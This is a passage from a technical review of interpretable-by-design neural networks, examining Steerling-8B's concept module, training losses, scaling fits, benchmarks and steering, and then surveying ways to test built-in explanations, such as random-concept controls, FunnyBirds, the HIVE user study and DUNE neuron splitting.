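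Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that deleting the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a residual may help a model learn but matter less afterwards, especially if training regularly removed parts of the residual.

If the library stays the same size, the module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows, from 89% in a model whose transformer has about ten million parameters to 4% in Steerling. But Madsen and colleagues hope to have millions of concepts eventually. Each known concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one to represent it, so a million would add about eight billion parameters and double the size of the model.

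To save space, all 101,196 unknown concepts are built from the same 256 basic lists of numbers. The unknown part can therefore vary in only 256 of 4,096 directions, so the residual has to cover more. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of concepts together accounted for about 80% of predictions, down from about 90%, with no loss of accuracy.

### Teaching the concepts their names

The training loss adds three penalties to the usual loss for predicting tokens, all with equal weight:

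$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The concept loss has to work with labels that apply to a whole chunk. If k<sub>c,t</sub> is concept c's activation at token t, the model's probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk is

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

where t runs over the masked tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.78. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label, averaged over all known concepts. One strong activation anywhere in the chunk is enough, so the loss doesn't teach the model which token expresses the concept. It also treats every concept without a label as absent, although the labelling model may simply have missed it.

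The finished model's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects concepts well. In tests on held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. If that is typical, a module that always gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs' reported AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts is better evidence. But if the AUC compares concepts within a passage, a concept that is present ranks below about 1,300 absent ones on average.

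The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply what the known ones leave out. The program subtracts the contribution of the correctly labelled concepts from h, and penalises the squared distance between the result and the unknown part. The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones already represent. Let Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown parts at M masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and let d be 4,096. Then

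$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(M-1)}\,\big\lVert \Psi^{\top}\Phi \big\rVert^2$$

Each entry of ΨᵀΦ measures how one number in the unknown part rises and falls with one number in the known part. The loss is zero if every such pair is uncorrelated. But uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with concept bottlenecks.

Early in training, the activations are unreliable, and the token loss would push them to carry any information that helps predict words, which is leakage. The program therefore starts by always feeding the true labels into the sum in place of the activations, then gradually reduces this to half of the time during pretraining.

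To see whether this helps, Madsen and colleagues measured alignment, which is how well the tokens whose logits a concept raises most match the concept's name. Mistral-Small rated the match from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, alignment reached about 3.7 when true labels were used half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when their use fell to zero during pretraining. Steerling itself scored 3.77 after a further training stage.

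That further stage phased out the true labels, because they aren't available when people use the model. Steerling therefore finished with the kind of joint training that produced leakage in image models, and its activations aren't restricted to yes or no. Madsen and colleagues track the concept loss, the independence loss, alignment, and the concepts' share of the prediction, but none of these measures how much information a known concept's activation carries beyond what the concept's name describes.

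### How much the named concepts explain

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues compare the absolute sizes of the three parts of the logit:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

For "rent", with parts of +2, −1 and +0.5, this is 3/3.5, or 0.86. Steerling averages 0.876. But a large contribution to a logit doesn't always affect the choice of token, as a second candidate, "location", illustrates:

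| | "rent" | "location" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | +2 | +2 |
| Unknown concepts | −1 | −1 |
| Residual | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The concepts add the same amount to both logits, so only the residual makes "rent" more likely. The measure still attributes 86% of each prediction to the concepts. Measuring the differences between competing tokens' logits would have avoided this problem.

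The measure also includes the unknown concepts, which have no names until someone examines them. If the known concepts had contributed nothing to "rent" and the unknown ones had contributed +3, the score would still be 0.86. Madsen and colleagues don't report a separate number for the known concepts.

The only outside measurement comes from Morishige (2026), a software engineer who ran the February version on a desktop machine. *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that for the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", known concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% at each token, and unknown concepts made up most of the rest. One sentence is too small a test to generalize from, and the calculation may differ from the official one. But if the result is typical, most of the 0.876 comes from concepts that nobody had named before training.

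The individual concepts were a mixed success. For the token "popular", the strongest known concept, with an activation of 0.98, was associated with the words "popular" and "famous". For "Python", the strongest was associated with data types in programming, such as "TypeString". Morishige suggests that the model recognised the topic through this more abstract idea. That may be right, but the concept's name is not enough evidence to tell.

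Guide Labs names the unknown concepts after training, by looking at the tokens whose logits they raise. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spellings, one for "you" in six languages and one for typing errors. Known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45 for coherence within the model, and unknown ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated both kinds as similarly crisp, based on their tokens and assigned names. The variables are built in, but these names are post-hoc explanations, so someone has to check each one against what the variable does in real text.

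### Does the model become easier to understand as it grows?

Madsen and colleagues argue that larger models of this kind are more interpretable as well as more capable. They trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, both as diffusion models and as ordinary left-to-right ones. The compute budgets listed for the models with concepts run from 10<sup>19</sup> to 3.09 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of only 31, though they describe the runs as covering three orders of magnitude. Training Steerling took about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

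To predict the loss of a larger model, they fitted a standard formula

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{P^{r}} + \frac{b}{D^{s}}$$

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that the fit also estimates. For diffusion models with concepts, the formula predicted a loss of 2.61 at Steerling's size, and the actual loss was 2.72. The model's typical probability for the right token was therefore about 10% lower than predicted, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation.

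The formula is less useful for estimating how much the concepts hurt performance. Its estimate of E is 1.94 with concepts, but the 90% interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47. Without concepts, the estimate is 2.66 and the interval runs from 1.95 to 2.84. Loss also fell faster with compute in the models with concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, where the concept module is far larger than the transformer and probably makes them worse than they should be. They don't report a direct test, which would compare Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

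The four measures of interpretability improved with compute in the small runs. Extrapolating them to Steerling gave mixed results:

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
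| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Steerling's independence loss was lower than the prediction from compute alone, but more than twice the prediction from parameters and tokens, which fitted the small models better. Madsen and colleagues say that the loss beat its prediction, which is true only of the compute-based one. They also estimated the best value each measure could reach. For the independence loss, the compute-based estimate has a 90% interval of 0 to 3.69, which is too wide to predict much about a larger model.

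Other results were less favourable. In the design without a residual, Ismail and colleagues found that only the independence of the representations improved as models grew. Concept detection stayed flat, as did how sharply each concept focused on particular tokens. Training Steerling to follow instructions slightly raised contribution, to 0.893, and alignment, to 3.81, but nearly doubled the independence loss, to 2.86. All these measures could improve without making it easier for a person to find out why the model gave an answer.

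### Trouble in pretraining, and the benchmarks

Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about three weeks on 320 graphics processors. The share of hidden tokens rose from around 20% to around 80% by the end, which left the model with little context to learn from. Its score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of training, as the known and unknown concepts began to represent overlapping information. The training text also contained too little mathematics and code, and the model responded poorly when people tried to steer it through its concepts.

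Madsen and colleagues saw some of these signs during the run but expected the scores to recover. In their small trials, the masking schedule that later caused trouble had done slightly better, and the problem with overlapping concepts had not shown up. This is a reason to be cautious about their other extrapolations from small models.

Another 150 billion tokens of training repaired much of the damage. This stage used a more even mixture of masking levels, more mathematics and code, and a stronger push away from the residual. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. The table compares the resulting model with six older models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. All figures are percentages.

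| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% behind in relative terms. Its lead over the two weakest models comes entirely from GSM8K, and it trails both on the average of the other six tests. The gap was wider after the models were trained to follow instructions, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests and five of its competitors averaged 45.4%. These comparisons show that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but they can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in training text, compute and design.

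### Steering and prompting

Named concepts could let people control the model as well as explain it. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, says that users can add, remove and combine concepts without retraining or prompt engineering. In one of Morishige's tests, strengthening a concept for landlord and tenant law shifted advice about choosing a flat towards rent payments and evictions. At a strength of 3 or more, the output collapsed into repeated tokens.

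Madsen and colleagues compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. Mistral-Small rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for its quality. Each rating was averaged over 72 concepts, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
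| After pretraining, no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text, so prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly Madsen and colleagues steered toward them. They explained that the model's training had not included this kind of intervention, which violates their own validity condition.

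During the further training, they therefore trained the model on steering, using labels for individual tokens. One added loss rewarded the model for activating the chosen concept, and another for producing the concept's characteristic words. Steering then scored about as well as prompting had earlier. They don't report how well prompting worked on the improved model, so the comparison is incomplete.

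Even successful steering wouldn't confirm the explanations, because it acts before the layer where the sum is exact. The program adds a multiple of the concept's vector, K<sub>c</sub>, to the hidden states of several layers inside the transformer. Those layers transform the addition in complicated ways, and it can also change the activations of other concepts, so the exact sum can't predict the result. Ismail and colleagues had described a more direct method, which changes a concept's activation at the last step. The sum predicts the immediate effect of that edit, as long as the residual stays fixed.

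Suppressing a concept also requires a correction at the output. Subtracting a publishing concept lowers the logits of words about publishing, but raises those of tokens whose logits the concept had been lowering, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only the concept's positive contributions. This avoids the side effect, but doesn't fully remove the concept from the sum.

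### Tracing an output to training text and to the prompt

Guide Labs also says that Steerling can trace its outputs to their sources. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing a harmful output to the training documents that "shaped" it. Madsen and colleagues claim only that the system finds training passages similar to the output, and say they don't estimate how much those passages influenced it.

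The search also measures similarity with a separate, much smaller embedding model, which turns each of the index's 11 billion chunks into 1,024 numbers. To search the index, a small network translates Steerling's internal values for a passage into the numbers that the embedding model would give the same passage. Steerling's developers write that such a search is meaningful if it reflects the model's own representation, and that this is guaranteed when the search and the prediction use the same encoder. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because the index comes from a different model. If the translation were perfect, the search would return the same chunks that the embedding model finds without Steerling. That can be useful for finding related documents, but it reveals little about where Steerling learned something.

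The claim about the prompt has a better foundation, because Steerling has seen masked tokens throughout its training. Replacing a word with a mask and recording the change in a logit would therefore be a valid test by the definition that Madsen and colleagues use. They instead use Integrated Gradients, which moves from the mask's numerical code x′<sub>i</sub> to the word's code x<sub>i</sub> in S small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

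$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\nabla_{x_i}\,\ell_y\big(x^{(s)}\big)$$

This path passes through codes partway between a word and a mask, which the model didn't see in training, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as a path through states the model was trained on. The unfamiliar codes don't matter if only one word moves at a time and the steps are small enough, because the gradients then add up to the effect of masking that word. In the usual version of the method, all the words move together, and how the total is divided among them depends on how the model responds to the unfamiliar codes. Madsen and colleagues don't specify which version they use, and they don't compare the scores with the effect of masking each word.

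## How to test whether a built-in explanation is true

The most direct test of any explanation is to use it to predict what a change will do, make the change, and compare the result with the prediction. This comparison is missing for Steerling's prompt scores.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Suppose an explanation divides a bird classifier's logit among five parts of the bird. The tester removes one part at a time from the picture and records how far the logit falls:

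| Part removed | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Wings | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Tail | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Feet | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Eyes | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The predictions are wrong by 0.34 on average, but their order is nearly right. The rank correlation, which compares only the order and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every predicted effect were ten times as large, so testers should also check the amounts when an explanation gives them.

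Removing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. If the network can recognise the species from either the beak or the wings, its answer may change only when both are removed. Testers can also remove parts in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parts, and Steerling's named concepts form about 569 million pairs.

The test is also informative only if the architecture doesn't already guarantee the result. For example, deleting a term from ProtoPNet's final sum always lowers the logit by exactly that term. Changing the picture or text is a harder test, provided that training included changes of that kind. The result is even more convincing if someone writes down a surprising prediction first, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that long lists would fool their bracket counter.

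### Controls

Accuracy is often offered as evidence that a concept bottleneck has learned its concepts. A simple control is to replace the named concepts with meaningless ones, train the rest of the model as before, and check whether accuracy drops. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why it may not drop when the bottleneck is added to a finished network whose internal values stay fixed.

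Suppose two internal values, a and b, hold everything the network needs for its answer. Two random mixtures of them might be a + b, which someone labels "striped", and a − b, labelled "red". The final classifier can recover a as half the sum of the two "concepts" and b as half their difference, and then answer as the original network did. More generally, suppose the internal values **a** vary only within the m directions given by the columns of a matrix U, and a random matrix P produces the concept scores **c** = P**a**. With at least m random concepts,

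$$\mathbf{a} = U(PU)^{+}\,\mathbf{c}$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that here undoes the mixing. On photographs in 100 classes, models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random ones. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck reached 90% accuracy with 64 random concepts. A design that spreads its concepts over a hierarchy of smaller decisions reached only 75%, so it gave the classifier less opportunity to exploit them.

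*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used random words to expose a different problem. With random words as its concepts, a model called VLG-CBM matched an ordinary network's accuracy on bird photographs while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Its labelling program had assigned each concept to particular species and marked it as present only in pictures of those species, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the species. Accuracy dropped substantially when De Santis and colleagues had every picture labelled for every concept. Their own method takes its concepts from features an ordinary network has already learned. These concepts beat random words when about three to five contributed to a prediction, but not when ten or more did.

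If a model with real concepts is no more accurate than a control with random ones, its accuracy can't show whether the real concepts are right. The model might still detect "striped" perfectly.

Randomising a network's weights provides a similar control for heat maps. If a map looks just as convincing afterwards, it can't depend on anything the network learned. The replication of Gao and colleagues' work used a nonsense task in a similar way to test circuits.

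Training a model more than once tests whether its explanations are stable. The model in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gets its concepts from a language model, which gives a different list each time. A second list changed ImageNet accuracy only from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind a decision could be quite different. Each explanation may be true of its own model, but neither should be taken as a fact about the photographs.

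Researchers also need an unconstrained network that gets the same tuning, for comparison. Wu and colleagues' five-unit network, for instance, showed that simply training a smaller network could achieve part of what tree regularisation did.

### Birds with known parts

Nobody knows which parts of a real photograph a network ought to use. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) therefore introduces a dataset of cartoon birds. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the designs for these parts allow 2,592 combinations. Fifty of these combinations serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

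Rendering the same bird again without its beak avoids the grey squares that make many tests of this kind invalid. Half of the training images also had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak is an ordinary input for these networks. If several species fitted the remaining parts, the training target gave them equal probability.

Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of network and explanation method from 0 to 1 on three qualities. Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the prediction, deleting them changes it, and the explanation doesn't mark irrelevant parts. Correctness is the rank correlation from the five-part example, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship:

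$$\text{correctness} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$$

The contrastivity test uses two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the pictured bird. The explanation for each species should highlight the pair that species shares with the bird. In the table, BagNet is a built-in method that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and VGG16 is an older image network.

| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
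|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Building in an explanation did not guarantee a good score. The B-cos network, a modified ResNet-50 with built-in explanations, ranked first but barely beat Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. Retraining the ordinary network changed its mean score by 0.008, so the difference in the means is too small to matter much. B-cos led more clearly in correctness, although its score of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.38.

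ProtoPNet's correctness score corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so the parts it ranked highest tended to matter least. The scoring method may explain some of this, because it has to convert rectangles around matched patches into scores for parts. Hesse and colleagues also warn against close comparisons between different types of explanation. But they checked 1,000 of ProtoPNet's matches directly, and only 510 shared a part with the prototype they supposedly resembled. 26.3% of the matched patches didn't touch any part of the bird.

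We can know how the images were made without knowing how a network classifies them. A network might recognise a species by its tail alone if no other species has that tail. The completeness score allows for this by accepting any set of parts that is enough to identify the species. Cartoon birds also lack compression traces, hospital tags and most of the other cues that mislead networks in practice, so a method that scores well on them may still be unreliable on photographs. A method that scores badly is unlikely to be reliable on photographs.

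### What people can do with an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts, such as radiologists grading knees, use the explanation in their real work. They say an important baseline is how much explanations written by people would help with the same work. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation or saying what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, such as the path length of a decision tree, instead of people. They consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that kind of model to be interpretable.

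*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is a human-grounded evaluation of Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the tree of prototypes that Nauta and colleagues later compared with PIP-Net. The researchers recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of 50 each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right one. The images were bird photographs with the species names hidden, so participants had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results in percent.

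| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the right answer of four, model correct | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Picked the right answer of four, model wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | not tested | not tested |

The explanations gave people only limited help in spotting mistakes. ProtoPNet did best in the first task. People using it believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but they still believed more than half of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, people did not do detectably better than guessing. Decision trees themselves probably didn't confuse them, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. In the second task, the post-hoc Grad-CAM beat all three built-in methods when the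 model was right, but when the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. This is a reason not to measure usefulness by preference.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hid the prototypes' activation values and grouped the prototypes by class, although many of these models don't reach decisions that way. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. ProtoTree participants, for example, made only the last two decisions in the tree. The objection weakens HIVE as a test of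 the models' full reasoning, but users who are overwhelmed by the full explanation will also need a simpler one. HIVE's participants also weren't bird experts, who might have noticed more.

The 2025 and 2026 studies of B-cos text explanations, concept precision and Steerling's concept names were smaller than HIVE or measured something else. None established that an explanation helped people catch a model's errors. Stan and colleagues reviewed work up to June 2025 and found few studies with human subjects.

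### When the test is also the training loss

A network trained with a penalty will usually score well on it, but this is weak evidence that the network has the property the penalty was meant to produce, because training lowers the penalty in whatever way is easiest. Network C, the X-ray classifier, had a gradient of exactly zero on the hospital tag and still depended on it. Steerling's low concept loss raises the same doubt. *interpretability isn't free*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a network could learn a simple-looking surface while it "gets the real work done elsewhere out of sight".

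Measuring the same penalty on new examples doesn't help much. It shows that the training generalised, but network C's gradient would also be zero for new patients, with or without the tag. The test needs to measure something that training didn't optimise.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they know every concept. They trained a detector for each concept, then classified the pictures from the detectors' outputs, once with a trained classifier and once with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. The rule works only if the detected concepts mean what their names say. Grounding DINO, like CLIP, can label concepts automatically. All figures are percentages.

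| Training data for the concept detectors | Concepts right | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

In the second row, the detectors were 98% accurate on pictures like those they were trained on, and the trained classifier made no errors. The failure was obvious only when the correct rule was used. In the last row, the correct rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes, although 85% of the individual concepts were right.

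The third row shows that bad labels don't always produce bad concepts. Let c̃(x) be the label used in training, c\*(x) the true one, and f(x) the network's internal values for picture x. For the usual losses and a simple linear detector, the wrong labels do no harm on average if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^{*}(x))\,f(x)\big] = 0$$

Random errors satisfy this because they are unrelated to what is in the picture. If a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors depend on what is in the picture, so the "boat" detector learns to respond to water.

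Most real datasets lack true labels for every concept. When the detectors were trained on a separate set of pictures, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training another classifier to tell those pictures from the ones in the task. The more easily the classifier can separate them, the less the detectors should be trusted. On the artificial pictures, the ease of separation had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors.

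Other designs need different tests. For a gradient penalty, testers can remove the forbidden input. For tree regularisation, they can change one measurement in a patient's record and see whether the tree and the network respond the same way. For a student trained to copy its teacher's heat maps, they can swap the backgrounds, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did.

### What the explanation costs

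How much accuracy a network loses by having a built-in explanation depends on what the researchers hold equal in the comparison. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck for knee X-rays matched an ordinary network's accuracy while training on about a quarter as many X-rays. But each X-ray needed eleven labels, ten for concepts and one for the grade, instead of the grade alone. The bottleneck therefore still required about 2.75 times as many labels in total, which is a disadvantage if radiologists' time is scarcer than X-rays.

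A comparison of sparse and dense models can also come out differently depending on whether it matches compute or parameters. Gao and colleagues' sparse models perform far worse than dense ones at equal compute, but sparsity might seem to help them if only nonzero weights are counted.

Concept bottlenecks should also be compared at equal explanation length. De Santis and colleagues measure the length by multiplying each concept's score by its weight for a class and taking the absolute value u. They then count the fewest concepts, κ, that supply a share τ of the total:

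$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \;\ge\; \tau \sum_{k} u_k$$

where u<sub>(s)</sub> is the s-th largest contribution. With contributions of 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2 and τ at 0.95, three concepts are enough. The average of κ over images and classes is the number of contributing concepts.

On the bird photographs, an ordinary network was 76.7% accurate. A label-free model fell 18.6 points short when five concepts contributed to each explanation, but only 5.6 points short on average across explanations of 5 to 30 concepts. De Santis and colleagues' model fell 3.0 points short with five concepts and 2.5 on average. Longer explanations narrow the gap partly through leakage, so a small loss of accuracy can mean that the explanation has become less trustworthy. In Stammer and colleagues' comparison on skin lesions, a rival method came closer to the teacher's accuracy than theirs, but it used about ten times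 as many concepts.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, a paper first released as *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, avoid any loss of accuracy by splitting a finished network's neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and violins. Its weights are 2 on a unit that detects fur, 3 on one that detects strings, and 1 on one that detects edges. The program finds the inputs that activate the neuron most, calculates how much each earlier unit contributed, and groups inputs with similar patterns of contributions. It then replaces the neuron with one part for each group:

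| | Fur | Strings | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "Dog" part | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Violin" part | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

The parts always add up to the original neuron, so the network's output stays the same. On ImageNet, the image network DINOv2 was 84.3% accurate before and after the split. The split raised the similarity score for the images that most activate a unit from 36.2 to 64.9. The best sparse autoencoder on this measure reached 56.9 and lowered accuracy to 82.9%. Across repeated runs, the parts were 91.7% similar, compared with 86.9% for a sparse autoencoder designed to be stable.

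A random split of the weights would also preserve accuracy, so the unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that the parts are meaningful. The similarity score is better evidence, as is a test in which suppressing the parts linked to an object removed it from image captions while disturbing the rest less than other methods did. The split network is also more work to read, because the layer has eight times as many units and parts of different neurons can represent the same concept. Because Bağcı and colleagues start from a finished network, their result doesn't show that training a network to be interpretable doesn't reduce accuracy.

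### How the eight cases have done

A dash in the table means that none of the studies discussed so far ran the test.

| Case | Predicting the effect of a change | Controls | Known ground truth | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalties | Mixed: a zero gradient can hide a large effect | Mixed: big gains over ordinary training on planted cues, little on skin images | Passed on simple decoys, partly on harder ones | – |
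| Tree regularisation | – | Mixed: a smaller network sometimes did as well, and repeated runs often differed | Mostly passed: seven of ten runs found the true rule on artificial data | One specialist found one tree sensible and another strange |
| Distilled rules and explanations | Failed for the "but" rule, by LIME's estimates | Failed for the "but" rule: most of the gain disappeared over 100 seeds | Failed: students followed the background more often than the bird | Weak pass: 18 of 30 people matched the student's map to the teacher's |
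| Concept bottlenecks | Mixed: corrections usually help but can do harm after leakage | Often failed: random concepts can do almost as well | Passed with true labels from the task, failed with some automatic ones | Trust followed concept precision |
| Prototypes | Failed: faint noise moved the matches | Mixed: accuracy close to ordinary networks, but prototypes vary between runs | Failed: 0.48 on FunnyBirds | Mixed: better than guessing, but people believed most wrong predictions |
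| B-cos networks | Partly passed: correctness of 0.69 on FunnyBirds | Mixed: far ahead of a post-hoc method on picture grids, nearly level on FunnyBirds | Mostly passed: 0.82 on FunnyBirds | Five students rated the text explanations well |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Passed for the bracket counter, failed for most single weights | Failed: pruning found a circuit for a task the model had never learned | – | – |
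| Steerling-8B | Exact by design at the last step, untested for words in the prompt | – | – | Names fitted their word lists, but the study didn't involve the model |
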